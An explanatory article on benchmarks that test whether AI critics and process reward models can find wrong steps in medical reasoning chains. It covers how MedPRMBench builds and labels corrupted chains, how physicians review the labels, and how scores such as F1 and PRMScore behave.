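# Step-level error detection benchmarks for medical reasoning: how critic models are scored on wrong steps, first errors and false alarms

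## What these benchmarks ask a critic to do

A step-level error detection benchmark for medical reasoning measures how well an AI model finds mistakes in clinical reasoning. Each item gives the model a clinical question and a numbered series of statements leading to an answer. The model has to say which statements are wrong, but does not have to answer the question itself. These benchmarks exist because language models now write out long reasoning before they name a diagnosis or treatment, and developers want a second model to check it. Developers can use the second model's verdicts in training or to help choose among several attempts at the same question. One such benchmark is MedPRMBench, which a team at Alibaba Group first released in April 2026 and has since revised heavily.

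*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case whose correct diagnosis is immature teratoma, a tumour that grows from germ cells. Step 5 of the reasoning cites a result for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a blood protein that doctors use as a marker for some germ cell tumours, but the case contains no such result. Steps 8 and 9 also rely on the invented result, but the reasoning still reaches the correct diagnosis.

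A grader who checks only the final answer gives this reasoning full marks. But a doctor who reads it may believe the patient's AFP was measured and not order the test. Although the answer is right here, an invented lab value could lead to the wrong diagnosis in the next patient. And when the final answer is wrong, checking it alone doesn't show which statement to fix.

### What goes in and what comes out

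The question consists of a case description and what the item asks about it, sometimes with answer options. A reasoning chain is the numbered sequence of statements, called steps, that leads from the question to an answer. MedPRMBench has two chains for every question, a clean chain in which no step is labeled "wrong" and a corrupted counterpart. Language models wrote one or more errors into the corrupted chain, and physicians reviewed them.

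A critic, one of two kinds of model that can do the checking, is a general language model prompted to judge each step. It reads the question and the numbered steps, then returns a list with a plus for each correct step and a minus for each wrong one. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 critics. Nine were large models accessed over the internet, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other eleven were smaller open models, five of them specialised for medicine.

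A process reward model, or PRM, is a model that developers have trained to give each step a score, usually the probability that the step is correct. In MedPRMBench the PRM computes a raw score for the plus symbol and another for the minus symbol at the end of each step. Call them z₊ and z₋. The probability that the step is correct is then

P(+) = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)).

Raw scores of 1.0 for plus and 0.2 for minus give a probability of 0.69 that the step is correct. The benchmark's threshold is 0.5, so the step passes. At that threshold, each step gets whichever symbol has the higher raw score, which puts a PRM's output in the same form as a critic's. The term "verifier" covers both. A PRM's probabilities are still available, so a user who wants a stricter checker can raise the threshold. The critics that Zheng and colleagues accessed over the internet returned only the symbols.

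Critics and process reward models (PRMs) differ more in how they are trained and used than in the underlying model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, appears in the paper both as a prompted critic and as a PRM trained on 6,870 further questions from the same pipeline.

Every step that a verifier judges ends in one of four outcomes.

| | Verifier marks the step wrong (−) | Verifier marks the step correct (+) |
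|---|---|---|
| **Label says wrong** | Caught error | Missed error |
| **Label says correct** | False alarm | Accepted correct step |

An item that the paper prints at length makes the table concrete. A 54-year-old woman has had a dull ache in her lower jaw for months. Years earlier, surgeons removed a nerve there. The correct diagnosis is foreign body neuralgia, which is nerve pain from material left behind in the tissue. The corrupted chain has four steps:

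1. Trigeminal neuralgia is out, because the pain is continuous.
2. Traumatic neuroma is out, because of imaging.
3. Infected root stumps lead the list, because an X-ray reportedly showed a retained fragment of tooth root.
4. The most likely diagnosis is foreign body neuralgia.

Only step 3 is labeled wrong, because the case mentions no such X-ray. The final answer is still correct, as in the AFP chain.

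Suppose a critic returns plus, minus, minus, plus. It has accepted steps 1 and 4, caught the error at step 3, and raised a false alarm at step 2. But step 2 rules out a neuroma "by imaging", and the case as printed contains no imaging. The critic's objection seems fair, yet the benchmark would still count it as a false alarm, because all four outcomes compare the critic's verdict with a label, and the label can be wrong.

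Two of the four steps in the clean chain for this item read, in full, "Standard processing applied." These steps are filler and contain no reasoning. A chain counts as clean if nobody labelled any of its steps wrong, which is a lower bar than good clinical thinking.

### From school arithmetic to clinical cases

The format comes from mathematics. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) had models mark worked solutions to grade-school word problems instead of solving the problems themselves. The model had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, find the first wrong step and explain the error.

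The requirement to explain the error mattered. One model in the study, a version of Llama 2 70B with extra training for this task, found the first wrong step in 327 of 1,573 flawed solutions, but human graders accepted its explanation in only 99 of those 327 cases. The model is old and weak by present standards, but the gap shows that a critic can identify the wrong step without being able to explain the error. MedPRMBench doesn't require an explanation. A critic that marks step 3 of the jaw-pain chain wrong gets credit even if it objected only to the diagnosis and missed the invented X-ray.

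In June 2024, many of the same researchers extended the idea to seven subjects, including physics, chemistry, logic and coding, in *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They collected 5,975 question-solution pairs, using solutions written by the language models GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral Medium. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution, explained why it was wrong and wrote a correction. They also checked solutions with correct final answers for faulty reasoning.

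ProcessBench followed in December 2024. Chujie Zheng and colleagues, a different team from the one behind MedPRMBench, assembled 3,400 human-labeled solutions to mathematics problems. The verifier must locate the first error in each solution, if there is one. The benchmark does not sort errors by kind.

When a critic has to find only the first error, the benchmark needs no rule for whether a step that reasons soundly from an earlier mistake is also wrong. In the AFP chain, this question arises at steps 8 and 9, which use a lab value made up in step 5. But the benchmark then doesn't score anything after the first error, including new, unrelated mistakes.

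PRMBench, from January 2025, labels every step. Song, Su and colleagues argued that existing tests looked mainly at whether steps were correct and could not show which kinds of error a PRM tends to miss. Their benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, and it sorts errors into nine types under three headings: simplicity (whether the reasoning avoids padding and circular reasoning), soundness (whether it is true and consistent) and sensitivity (whether it respects the conditions of the problem). The same team later built a set from physics, chemistry and biology. *PRMBench* reports that the PRMs they tested did worse on this set than on the original problems, an early sign that skill at checking mathematics does not automatically carry over to other subjects.

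MedPRMBench keeps PRMBench's three headings and also labels every step. It has 6,500 test questions from seven existing medical question sets, 13,000 chains and 113,910 step labels. It expands PRMBench's nine error types to 14: seven keep their names but are interpreted clinically, two are redefined, and five are new. A corrupted chain averages 9.6 steps, 3.3 of them wrong, and the first error tends to come around step 3. A verifier that stopped at the first error would therefore leave most of the wrong steps in a typical chain unmarked.

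MR-Ben contained 828 medical items before MedPRMBench appeared. Zeng and colleagues drew them from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Only 31% of the medical solutions were correct, so roughly 570 have a marked first error. The first version of the MedPRMBench paper therefore made too strong a claim when it presented MedPRMBench as the first medical benchmark of its kind. The current abstract does not make this claim. The paper's survey of earlier work fairly describes MR-Ben as limited to one category of error, but does not mention that it includes medical questions.

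MedPRMBench still improves on MR-Ben in narrower ways. MR-Ben marks one wrong step per solution, does not sort clinical errors by type, and required only a bachelor's degree of its annotators, while 86 hospital physicians reviewed MedPRMBench. The older benchmark is better in one respect, because its errors are mistakes that models actually made, though those models are now rather dated. MedPRMBench's errors are constructed, and Zheng and colleagues list a set of naturally occurring errors as future work.

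### What medicine changes

A mathematics problem usually states everything the solver needs, and a checker can redo the calculation, but a clinical step can be true in general and still wrong for the patient. Questions in MedPRMBench average 917 characters, against 153 in PRMBench, and much of the checking consists of comparing a step with that text. One printed case describes a farmer whose legs tremble when he stands and stop when he sits or lies down. The corrupted chain states that the case "clearly confirms" a tremor that persists while sitting, and moves from there to Parkinson's disease. A verifier can catch this error by rereading the case, without knowing any neurology. Other errors also require medical knowledge. For example, an adult dose in a child's treatment plan looks fine to a reader who knows only the adult dose.

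Some errors are missing checks. In one MedPRMBench item, a young man on the antipsychotic drug clozapine develops an itchy rash when he gets hot and sweats. The corrupted chain includes the claims that this pattern is benign and that serious allergic emergencies need no priority. It reads smoothly but omits exercise-induced anaphylaxis, which can be fatal.

Omissions are hard to label in this format because a missing step has no number for the verifier to mark. MedPRMBench instead labels a step that proceeds without the missing check. In one item, the clean chain cites blood tests to rule out the destruction of red blood cells as the cause of a man's anaemia. The corrupted chain proceeds "under the assumption" that such destruction is not the main cause, and the benchmark gives that sentence the minus label.

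This is workable, but it makes the gap easier to see than it often is in practice, where a model may leave the matter out entirely and still write only true sentences. This kind of failure seems to be common. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) graded the reasoning of five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Nearly 90% of the steps were correct, but the models often left out critical ones. A verifier that judged each of those steps perfectly could still pass a chain with a dangerous omission.

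Medicine also allows more than one good plan. For some early cancers, guidelines support both surgery and focused radiotherapy, so a verifier should accept a sound chain that ends in either. Zheng and colleagues want it to catch the error of claiming that only one option is acceptable. In mathematics, different solutions to a problem normally reach the same answer, so a checker who knows that answer can compare a solution against it. Doctors who reasonably disagree about a treatment plan could also disagree about how to label the reasoning behind it.

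A verifier also has to catch steps that invent results missing from the case. Clinicians routinely decide with tests missing, and sound reasoning treats those results as unknown or includes a request for the test. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a case with no kidney results, where the reasoning includes the claim that creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is normal and that contrast dye is therefore safe. The AFP result is the same sort of error. Its value might be plausible for a patient with this tumour, so the verifier can't rely on medical knowledge alone and has to notice that the number isn't in the case.

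## How flawed reasoning chains are built and labelled

Testing a critic requires knowing which steps are wrong. MedPRMBench started with sound reasoning chains, used language models to introduce errors into some of the steps, and then asked physicians whether the altered steps were wrong. This method gives control over which kinds of error to include, but the initial labels only record which steps were edited, and an edited step isn't always wrong.

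### From exam question to clean chain

One of the 6,500 test questions asks which structure breaks most often when a shoulder dislocates backwards. The correct answer, out of ten options, is the front of the humeral head, the ball at the top of the upper arm bone.

The question comes from MedXpertQA, one of seven sets that Zheng and colleagues pooled. MedQA, MedMCQA, MedExpQA and the medical part of MMLU also contain exam questions. PubMedQA has yes-no-maybe questions about research findings, and MedCaseReasoning draws on published case reports. Together the sets hold about 226,000 questions, many of them too easy to be useful. To remove these, the team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answer every question eight times and kept those it got right four times or fewer.

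"Hard" therefore means hard to answer for a model that is now far behind the best. An error in a difficult case, like the one about the farmer's tremor, can still be easy to spot. The team deliberately kept questions that GPT-4o-mini missed all eight times. Many of these will be difficult cases, but a model will also fail every time if the answer key is wrong.

MedCaseReasoning comes with reasoning written by experts, usually a numbered list of the diagnoses they considered and why they rejected each one. A program splits this text into steps at the numbers. These expert-written chains account for 3,711 of the 6,500 test questions, or 57%. For the other six sets, including the one with the shoulder question, language models wrote the reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 took turns, with up to five attempts per question, until one reached the correct answer in the required format.

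Selecting chains by their final answer lets through right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which these benchmarks are meant to catch. Physicians later checked for this fault and judged the original reasoning wrong in 5.3% of records with generated chains and 17.7% of those with expert-written chains. The higher rate for experts is surprising. Their chains are terse notes that a program has cut into pieces, so some steps may look wrong only because they lack context. Faults may also be harder to find in a model's fluent prose. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

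The accepted reasoning for the shoulder question is mostly mechanical. A force drives the humeral head backwards, typically while the arm is bent forward, held across the body and turned inward. The front of the head strikes the rear rim of the socket, which leaves a dent in the head. This dent, called a reverse Hill-Sachs lesion, is seen in the vast majority of these dislocations.

Three models (Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) then broke this text into triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object. One triplet links the impact to a compression fracture through the relation "leads to". The team kept a triplet if at least two models had produced it in similar form. To measure similarity, the team converted each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The threshold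 was 0.7 for subjects and objects and 0.6 for relations. For the shoulder question, the team kept 10 of 36 triplets.

The surviving triplets form a graph, with medical concepts as nodes and relations as links. A program finds the node closest in meaning to the correct answer and keeps everything connected to it. The shoulder graph needed one repair because two models had phrased the same idea slightly differently and the program had treated the phrases as separate concepts. The pipeline then turned the graph back into eight numbered sentences, which became the clean chain.

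Each step also has two annotations for later use. One rates how much harm an error in that step could do, on a four-level scale, and the other records whether the next step depends on it. In the shoulder chain, six steps have the second-highest harm level and two have the level below. No step is marked as a prerequisite, which is odd because in one step a blow causes a fracture and the next step names the fracture.

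For generated chains, the team also scored how central each node v is to the argument:

criticality(v) = 0.4 × betweenness(v) + 0.35 / distance(v) + 0.25 × degree(v) / (highest degree in the graph)

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Distance is the number of links to the conclusion, and degree is the number of links that touch the node. The pipeline is more likely to put errors in steps with high scores, because errors there do more damage to the argument. The team chose the score's weights by hand. Shifting one weight by 0.1 changed the top-ranked node in 1.5% to 14% of cases, depending on the weight.

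The graph matters less than its share of the paper suggests. Expert-written chains are annotated only with the notes on harm and prerequisites, so the graph shaped fewer than half of the test items. Zheng and colleagues also did not compare using the graph with picking steps at random, and they do not claim that it made the errors better.

### Putting the errors in

Another test item shows the editing more clearly. A 37-year-old man has severe pain in his upper jaw, near dental implants, and a scan shows a lesion 3.5 millimetres across. The clean chain has six steps, with osteoid osteoma, a small benign bone tumour, as the main candidate. Step 4 sets aside two other benign growths because they usually cause no symptoms, and step 6 distinguishes another condition by its appearance on the scan.

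A language model first selects which of the benchmark's 14 error types would make sense for the item. False medical facts, invented findings and misleading distractors count as applicable to every item. The pipeline then draws one to three types at random, favouring those furthest below their target share of the dataset. The implant case received two errors, one of contextual applicability and one of quantitative correctness.

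Each error type is confusingly named after the quality that the error removes, so "non-redundancy" is the type for redundant steps. The last column counts the test chains that contain each type, and a chain can appear in several rows.

| Group | Error type | Edit that creates it | Relation to PRMBench | Test chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Insert an unnecessary step | Kept | 1,555 |
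| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Insert a circular argument | Kept | 1,028 |
| Soundness | Evidence-based soundness | Replace a medical fact with a false one | Redefined | 4,020 |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Make one step contradict another | Kept | 1,481 |
| Soundness | Contextual applicability | Ignore the patient's age, condition or setting | Redefined | 1,098 |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | Contradict the case in an overconfident tone | Kept | 1,137 |
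| Soundness | Safety awareness | Remove a safety check | New | 1,483 |
| Soundness | Information grounding compliance | Invent a finding | New | 2,640 |
| Soundness | Trajectory reasoning | Reverse the order of causes or events | New | 1,306 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | Delete a step that later steps need | Kept | 998 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | Insert a misleading distractor | Kept | 977 |
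| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Dismiss valid alternatives | Kept | 667 |
| Sensitivity | Quantitative correctness | Alter a number | New | 892 |
| Sensitivity | Differential diagnosis coverage | Narrow the list of possible diagnoses | New | 1,860 |

False medical facts appear in 62% of the test chains, and overall results depend heavily on how well a critic catches them. The error type counts add up to about 3.25 types per chain, more than the one to three that the pipeline was designed to insert. Presumably the physicians labelled additional types when they reviewed the steps.

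The error types overlap. In one published example, the model invented a consensus statement from a medical society, with a made-up accuracy figure, that steered the reasoning towards the wrong infection. Zheng and colleagues use this chain to illustrate both evidence-based soundness and deception resistance, but it would illustrate invented findings equally well.

A language model makes each edit using the clean chain, the target step, a definition of the error type, notes on how that type differs from similar ones, and two worked examples. Three models take turns. Each version they produce contains one type of error, and a model can then merge two or three versions into one chain. In the implant case, the new step 4 keeps the two benign growths as leading candidates for a man of 37 on the grounds that they commonly cause pain in children and adolescents. The new step 6 changes 3.5 millimetres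 to 3.5 centimetres, which makes the lesion large enough to suggest osteoblastoma, a related but bigger tumour.

The model also lists the steps it changed, but models make mistakes in such lists, so a program compares the two chains. It lines up the steps, allowing for insertions that shift the numbering, and marks each step as identical, replaced or new. It then corrects the model's list by removing steps that didn't change and adding changed steps that the model left out. For the implant case, this leaves steps 4 and 6, which get the minus labels.

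The comparison records edits exactly, but it can't show whether an edit made a step false. A harmless rewording also counts as a change, and a physician must confirm that it isn't an error.

Steps after the inserted error are harder to label. When a model inserts a false claim, it often has to adjust later steps so that the chain still reads smoothly, and the instructions for at least one error type tell it to do so. The printed items mark some of these later steps as errors but not others. In the chain about the farmer's tremor, step 2 contains the false claim and step 3 builds on it, and both are marked as errors. Step 4 wrongly concludes that the farmer has Parkinson's disease but is not marked. Under these labels, a critic that also flags step 4 is counted as raising a false alarm.

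### What the physicians decide

All 86 reviewers are practising physicians at hospitals in the top tier of China's accreditation system. An annotator reads the question, both chains and the pipeline's proposed error labels, then judges whether the original reasoning is correct and whether the labels mark the errors in the right places. If not, the annotator supplies a correction. A second physician then checks the record. The second physicians corrected 2,735 of 15,982 records, or 17%. A later spot check of 504 records found no further errors.

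When an annotator finds a mistake in the original reasoning, a language model uses the annotator's correction to rewrite the clean chain but not the corrupted one, which can leave the old mistake in the corrupted chain. This appears to have happened in one printed item, about a ten-year-old boy with seizures and a brain mass. In the clean chain, a positive interferon-gamma release assay, a blood test for tuberculosis, raises suspicion of a tuberculous mass. In the corrupted chain, the same result points to neurocysticercosis, a tapeworm infection that the test does not detect. The printed labels mark only two unnecessary tests, which the model had inserted earlier in the chain. Most likely, the original reasoning contained the tapeworm error and the correction was applied only to the clean chain. A critic that flagged the error would lose points because the labels don't include it.

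The same rewriting may have introduced the filler in the jaw-pain item's clean chain, since the corrupted chain has real clinical statements in the same places. Reviewing the physicians' corrections is a separate task from reviewing a model's rewrites of them.

Whenever a physician proposed a correction, three language models voted on whether it was justified, and the team discarded the whole case unless at least two voted yes. This removed 1,600 of the 14,981 completed annotations, or 10.7%. The team also removed two cases whose corrected labels no longer contained any error, which left 13,379 questions, with 6,879 for training and 6,500 for testing. Nine of the training questions were later found to overlap with the test set. The test set has 113,910 labelled steps, of which 59,174 are in corrupted chains.

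Zheng and colleagues present the vote as a guard against one reviewer's idiosyncrasies, and discarding a disputed case is safer than letting models overrule a doctor. But the models voted only when a physician disputed the pipeline's labels, so the vote could not catch labels that a physician wrongly approved. The excluded cases are those in which a physician thought the pipeline had made a mistake and the models disagreed.

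Excluding the 1,600 cases probably makes the benchmark easier. Some will have been bad corrections, and the labels are cleaner without them. Others will have involved subtle errors that a doctor could see and the models could not, and critics should be tested on those errors. The filter may also favour particular critics, because GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 voted on corrections to the error labels and are also among the 20 critics tested. Scoring critics on the excluded cases, with a new panel of physicians to settle the labels, would show how large these effects are.

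### How far two physicians agree

Two physicians independently judged whether each of the 5,763 steps in 1,000 expert-written items was wrong. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps.

Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who marked steps at random would still match fairly often, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each physician marks a step wrong. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The published value of 0.69 implies that the physicians would have agreed on about 50.5% of steps by chance. Their observed agreement was 34.2 percentage points higher, which is 69% of the 49.5 points possible above chance.

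By the usual conventions this is substantial agreement, but two hospital physicians still disagreed about whether the reasoning was wrong on about 880 steps. Both physicians could see the pipeline's proposed labels, and they counted as agreeing if neither objected to a label, so two hurried reviewers could agree perfectly. Physicians who had to find the errors unaided would probably agree less.

The 84.7% agreement figure is for first judgments. The released labels should be more reliable because they also went through a checker and the model vote. Nobody measured agreement on the generated chains, which make up 43% of the test set.

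One percentage point of accuracy on the corrupted chains is about 590 steps, while physicians' first judgments would have differed on roughly 9,000 if they split on other chains as often as they did on the shared sample. Random label errors would not matter much when comparing two critics, because they would lower both scores about equally and leave the order unchanged. Consistent errors could favour one critic over the other. For instance, if the labels treat steps that build on an earlier error as correct, a critic that does the same gains points without being any better at medicine. The overall scores of the three best prompted critics are within two points of each other. Such labelling conventions could easily produce a difference that small, but not a gap of ten or twenty points.

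Physician review of the labels improves the trained model. Zheng and colleagues trained their PRM with and without physician-reviewed labels, using the same questions and three random seeds for each version. Without the review, error recall (the share of wrong steps that the model flags) fell from 76.7% to 70.1%, and the share of clean chains in which it flagged at least one step rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

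The benchmark's overall score fell by only 1.7 points, partly because the unreviewed version accepted slightly more of the correct steps in corrupted chains. This score alone therefore understates the review's benefit. However, the team tested both versions against physician-reviewed labels. A model trained on reviewed labels also learns the reviewers' habits, which may account for some of the 6.55 points.

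### Other ways to obtain wrong steps

ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark, uses errors that models made on their own. This avoids edits that turn out not to be errors, and it tests critics on the kind of mistakes they would be used to catch. But these errors take work to find. Physicians found fault with only 5.3% of the generated chains in MedPRMBench, so they read about 19 chains for every flawed one. Those chains had all reached the right answer, so a less selective sample would contain more errors. Even then, the benchmark's designers couldn't choose which types of error to include, and they wouldn't have a matching clean chain for each flawed one.

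Benchmarks of clinical notes avoid the problem of later steps by changing only one thing. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or with exactly one error. Most come from MedQA exam questions. In one, a newborn has a broken collarbone, and the correct next step is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote this answer into the case description as part of the note, then made a second version with a wrong answer option in its place. Exam writers choose wrong options to be plausible, so this method yields believable errors in known places.

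The other 488 texts are real notes from hospitals in the University of Washington system. Four medical students put errors into 244 of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader can always find it and the labels are easy to defend. This rule excludes errors that nothing else in the note contradicts, such as a wrong dose in a record that doesn't otherwise mention dosing.

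Two doctors took the MEDEC test on 569 of the notes, without seeing the labels. One correctly judged whether a text contained an error in 80% of cases, and the other in 72%. When they also had to identify the sentence with the error, both scored about 66%. So doctors working unaided often disagreed with the label, even with one planted error per text. MedPRMBench's chains typically contain several errors, and its physicians reviewed proposed labels instead of searching for errors themselves.

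In *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this design to ten error types and to English, Chinese and Arabic. They also wrote one correct and one incorrect exam option into a note, and language models did much of the writing. Researchers who spoke each language removed material the models had made up, and two clinicians reviewed every item. The clinicians found the wrong type label on 7.5% of items in the English test set, and about 60% of those mistakes were confusions between "management" and "treatment". In the Arabic set, they found problems in about 12% of items, including outdated procedures. If clinicians have trouble telling ten types apart when each note contains a single error, the 14 overlapping types in MedPRMBench deserve some caution.

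Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained a PRM on planted errors. They divided model-written clinical notes into steps and had language models insert errors that doctors had helped to define, which produces training data cheaply and in bulk. The PRM told sound notes from ones with planted errors 98.8% of the time, but picked the note that physicians preferred only 56.2% of the time. Physicians may prefer a note for its clarity or length as well as its accuracy, so the gap doesn't measure how unrealistic the errors were. It does show that near-perfect detection of planted errors is a poor guide to how well a PRM predicts physicians' preferences.

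Two further methods start from chains that models wrote naturally, and do without human annotators. Both exist to label training data. MedS3, a medical PRM from 2025, uses a version of a method that researchers first developed for mathematics. To judge a step, a model takes the chain up to that point and completes it several times. The step's label depends on how many of the N completions reach the correct answer:

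soft label = (completions that reach the correct answer) / N

The hard label is a more generous version of the soft label. It is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. If two of eight completions succeed, the step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. The method needs only an answer key, so a developer can label as many chains as they have the compute to complete.

Whether completions from a step reach the right answer does not reliably show whether the step itself is correct. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a patient with eye symptoms from Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. The first two steps correctly link the eyes to the thyroid, but they received low scores because the completions went wrong later. A wrong step can also be labelled correct. In the teratoma chain from MedPRMBench, the reasoning reaches the correct diagnosis despite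 the invented AFP result. Completions from that step would probably reach it too, so the invented result would pass as correct.

Yun and colleagues replaced the completions with a large language model acting as a judge. Their program retrieves passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and research literature. The judge reads these passages along with the question, the correct answer and the chain, and marks each step as correct or wrong. They compared the methods with expert annotations on 180 steps. On easy questions, the judge's labels correlated with the experts' at 0.74, against 0.64 for soft completion-based labels and 0.70 for hard ones. On difficult questions, the judge's correlation was 0.71, while the soft and hard labels dropped to 0.34 and 0.31. This drop makes sense because most completions fail on a hard question even when the early steps are good.

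The 180 steps come from only six questions, three easy and three hard, so the exact figures could change considerably with different questions. The direction of the result is more believable because there is a clear reason for it. The whole training set cost less than $20.

The judge is given the correct answer, so it may mark a reasonable early hypothesis as wrong because the hypothesis turned out to be false. A doctor who first considers appendicitis and then rules it out hasn't made an error. No physician reviews the labels, so errors the judge fails to recognize go unlabelled. Retrieved guidelines help more with general medical facts than with facts about the patient, such as whether anyone measured AFP.

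## Scoring every step: error recall, F1 and PRMScore

Once every step has a label, each of a critic's verdicts can be counted as a caught error, a missed error, a false alarm or an accepted correct step. Combining these four counts into one number is harder, because designers have to decide how much to penalize a missed error compared with a false alarm. They have made this choice in different ways, and have sometimes used the same name for different quantities.

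### From four counts to one score

Let c be the number of caught errors, m the missed errors, f the false alarms and a the accepted correct steps. There are then c + m wrong steps and a + f correct ones. Three simple ratios follow:

error recall = c / (c + m)

correct-step acceptance = a / (a + f)

precision = c / (c + f)

Correct-step acceptance is the share of correct steps that the critic does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong. A doctor who has to read every flag cares about precision because it determines how much of that reading is wasted on false alarms.

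None of these is enough alone. A critic gets perfect error recall by flagging everything, and it can get perfect precision by flagging one glaring mistake and ignoring the rest. The usual remedy is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

error-class F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (2c + f + m)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 1.0, the ordinary average would be 0.65, but F1 is 0.46.

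The count a doesn't appear in this formula, so a critic gets no direct credit for accepting sound reasoning. A second F1 fills the gap by making correct steps the class to find:

correct-class F1 = 2a / (2a + f + m)

Here recall is the same thing as correct-step acceptance, and precision is the share of accepted steps that really are correct. PRMScore is the average of the two:

PRMScore = ½ × error-class F1 + ½ × correct-class F1

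PRMScore comes from *PRMBench*, the mathematics benchmark. Its designers cared mostly about finding errors and began with error-class F1, but they added F1 for correct steps because they worried that a model's tendency to answer "correct" or "wrong" would distort the score. Their paper says the weights were chosen to separate the models as far as possible. It doesn't give the weights, but the published results fit equal ones. Zheng and colleagues state that MedPRMBench uses equal weights.

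### Four critics on one chain

In an invented example, a ten-step chain of reasoning concerns a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Step 4 cites a kidney test that nobody ran, step 7 gets the dose of a blood thinner wrong, and step 8 starts the drug without checking for bleeding risk. The other seven steps are correct. Four critics read the chain. Critic A flags steps 4 and 7; B flags all ten; C flags steps 2, 4, 7 and 8; and D flags none.

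| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught errors (c) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Missed errors (m) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms (f) | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepted correct steps (a) | 7 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Precision | 2/2 = 1.000 | 3/10 = 0.300 | 3/4 = 0.750 | undefined |
| Error recall | 2/3 = 0.667 | 3/3 = 1.000 | 3/3 = 1.000 | 0/3 = 0.000 |
| Correct-step acceptance | 7/7 = 1.000 | 0/7 = 0.000 | 6/7 = 0.857 | 7/7 = 1.000 |
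| Error-class F1 | 4/5 = 0.800 | 6/13 = 0.462 | 6/7 = 0.857 | 0/3 = 0.000 |
| Correct-class F1 | 14/15 = 0.933 | 0/7 = 0.000 | 12/13 = 0.923 | 14/17 = 0.824 |
| PRMScore | 0.867 | 0.231 | 0.890 | 0.412 |

B has perfect error recall but the worst PRMScore of the four critics. Ranking them by error recall alone would tie B with C, even though B's output contains no information about the chain.

D's output contains no information either, yet D scores 0.412 to B's 0.231, only because most of the steps in this chain are correct. If seven of the ten steps were wrong instead of three, the two scores would swap.

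A and C make one mistake each, so they would tie at 0.9 on plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels. D would get a respectable-looking 0.7. C has the higher PRMScore because A missed one of only three wrong steps, while C raised a false alarm on one of seven correct steps, and a mistake on the rarer kind of step lowers the score more. That ranking seems reasonable here, since A missed the bleeding check and C's false alarm takes perhaps a minute of a reader's time. But the formula doesn't account for how serious a mistake is clinically, so A would get the same score if it had caught the bleeding check and missed a trivial slip instead.

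Real critics come close to both extremes. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, flags 85.7% of the wrong steps in MedPRMBench's corrupted chains, the highest error recall of the 20 critics that Zheng and colleagues tested. But it accepts only 15.9% of the correct steps, and its PRMScore of 39.0 is the lowest of the 20. Meditron3-8B, an open medical model, accepts 96.4% of correct steps but flags only 9.7% of wrong ones, and has a PRMScore of 46.8.

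Adding a critic's error recall to its correct-step acceptance gives a quick check on whether it beats chance, because a critic that flags steps at random, at any rate, totals about 100%. The sum is 101.6% for QwQ-32B and 106.1% for Meditron3-8B, so neither does much better than chance. GPT-5.4, the best of the prompted critics, reaches 153.3%.

### How the share of wrong steps moves the score

Let p be the share of steps that are wrong. A critic that flags everything gets a PRMScore of p / (1 + p), and one that flags nothing gets (1 − p) / (2 − p). With p at 0.3, these formulas give the scores of B and D.

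The second formula can be solved for p on MedPRMBench because Zheng and colleagues trained one version of their PRM without any wrong steps. It learned to accept every step and scored 38.5. Setting (1 − p) / (2 − p) equal to 0.385 gives a p of about 0.374, so about 37% of the steps in the corrupted test chains are wrong, or about 22,100 of 59,174. The averages of 3.3 wrong steps in 9.6 imply a slightly lower share, 34%, but they also cover the training questions.

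The main PRM provides a check on this figure. It flags 75.7% of wrong steps and accepts 95.2% of correct ones. Per 1,000 steps, with 374 of them wrong, that means:

- 283 caught errors and 91 missed errors
- 30 false alarms and 596 accepted correct steps

From the unrounded counts, the error-class F1 is 82.4 and the correct-class F1 is 90.8. The paper reports 82.5 and 90.8, and rounding in the two published rates can explain the difference. The close match suggests that the paper pools the counts across all chains before computing F1, which would give a twenty-step chain twice the weight of a ten-step chain.

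Outside the benchmark, 37% would be a very high share of wrong steps. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* found that nearly 90% of the steps written by five models were correct, and newer models presumably do better. Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong and that the PRM still catches the same share of errors and accepts the same share of correct steps. Of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong, and the PRM catches 38 of them and misses 12. It accepts 904 of the 950 correct steps and falsely flags 46. Its error-class F1 drops from 82.5 to 56.7, its correct-class F1 rises from 90.8 to 96.9, and its PRMScore falls from 86.6 to 76.8. Precision falls from about 90% to 45%, so most of its flags would be wrong.

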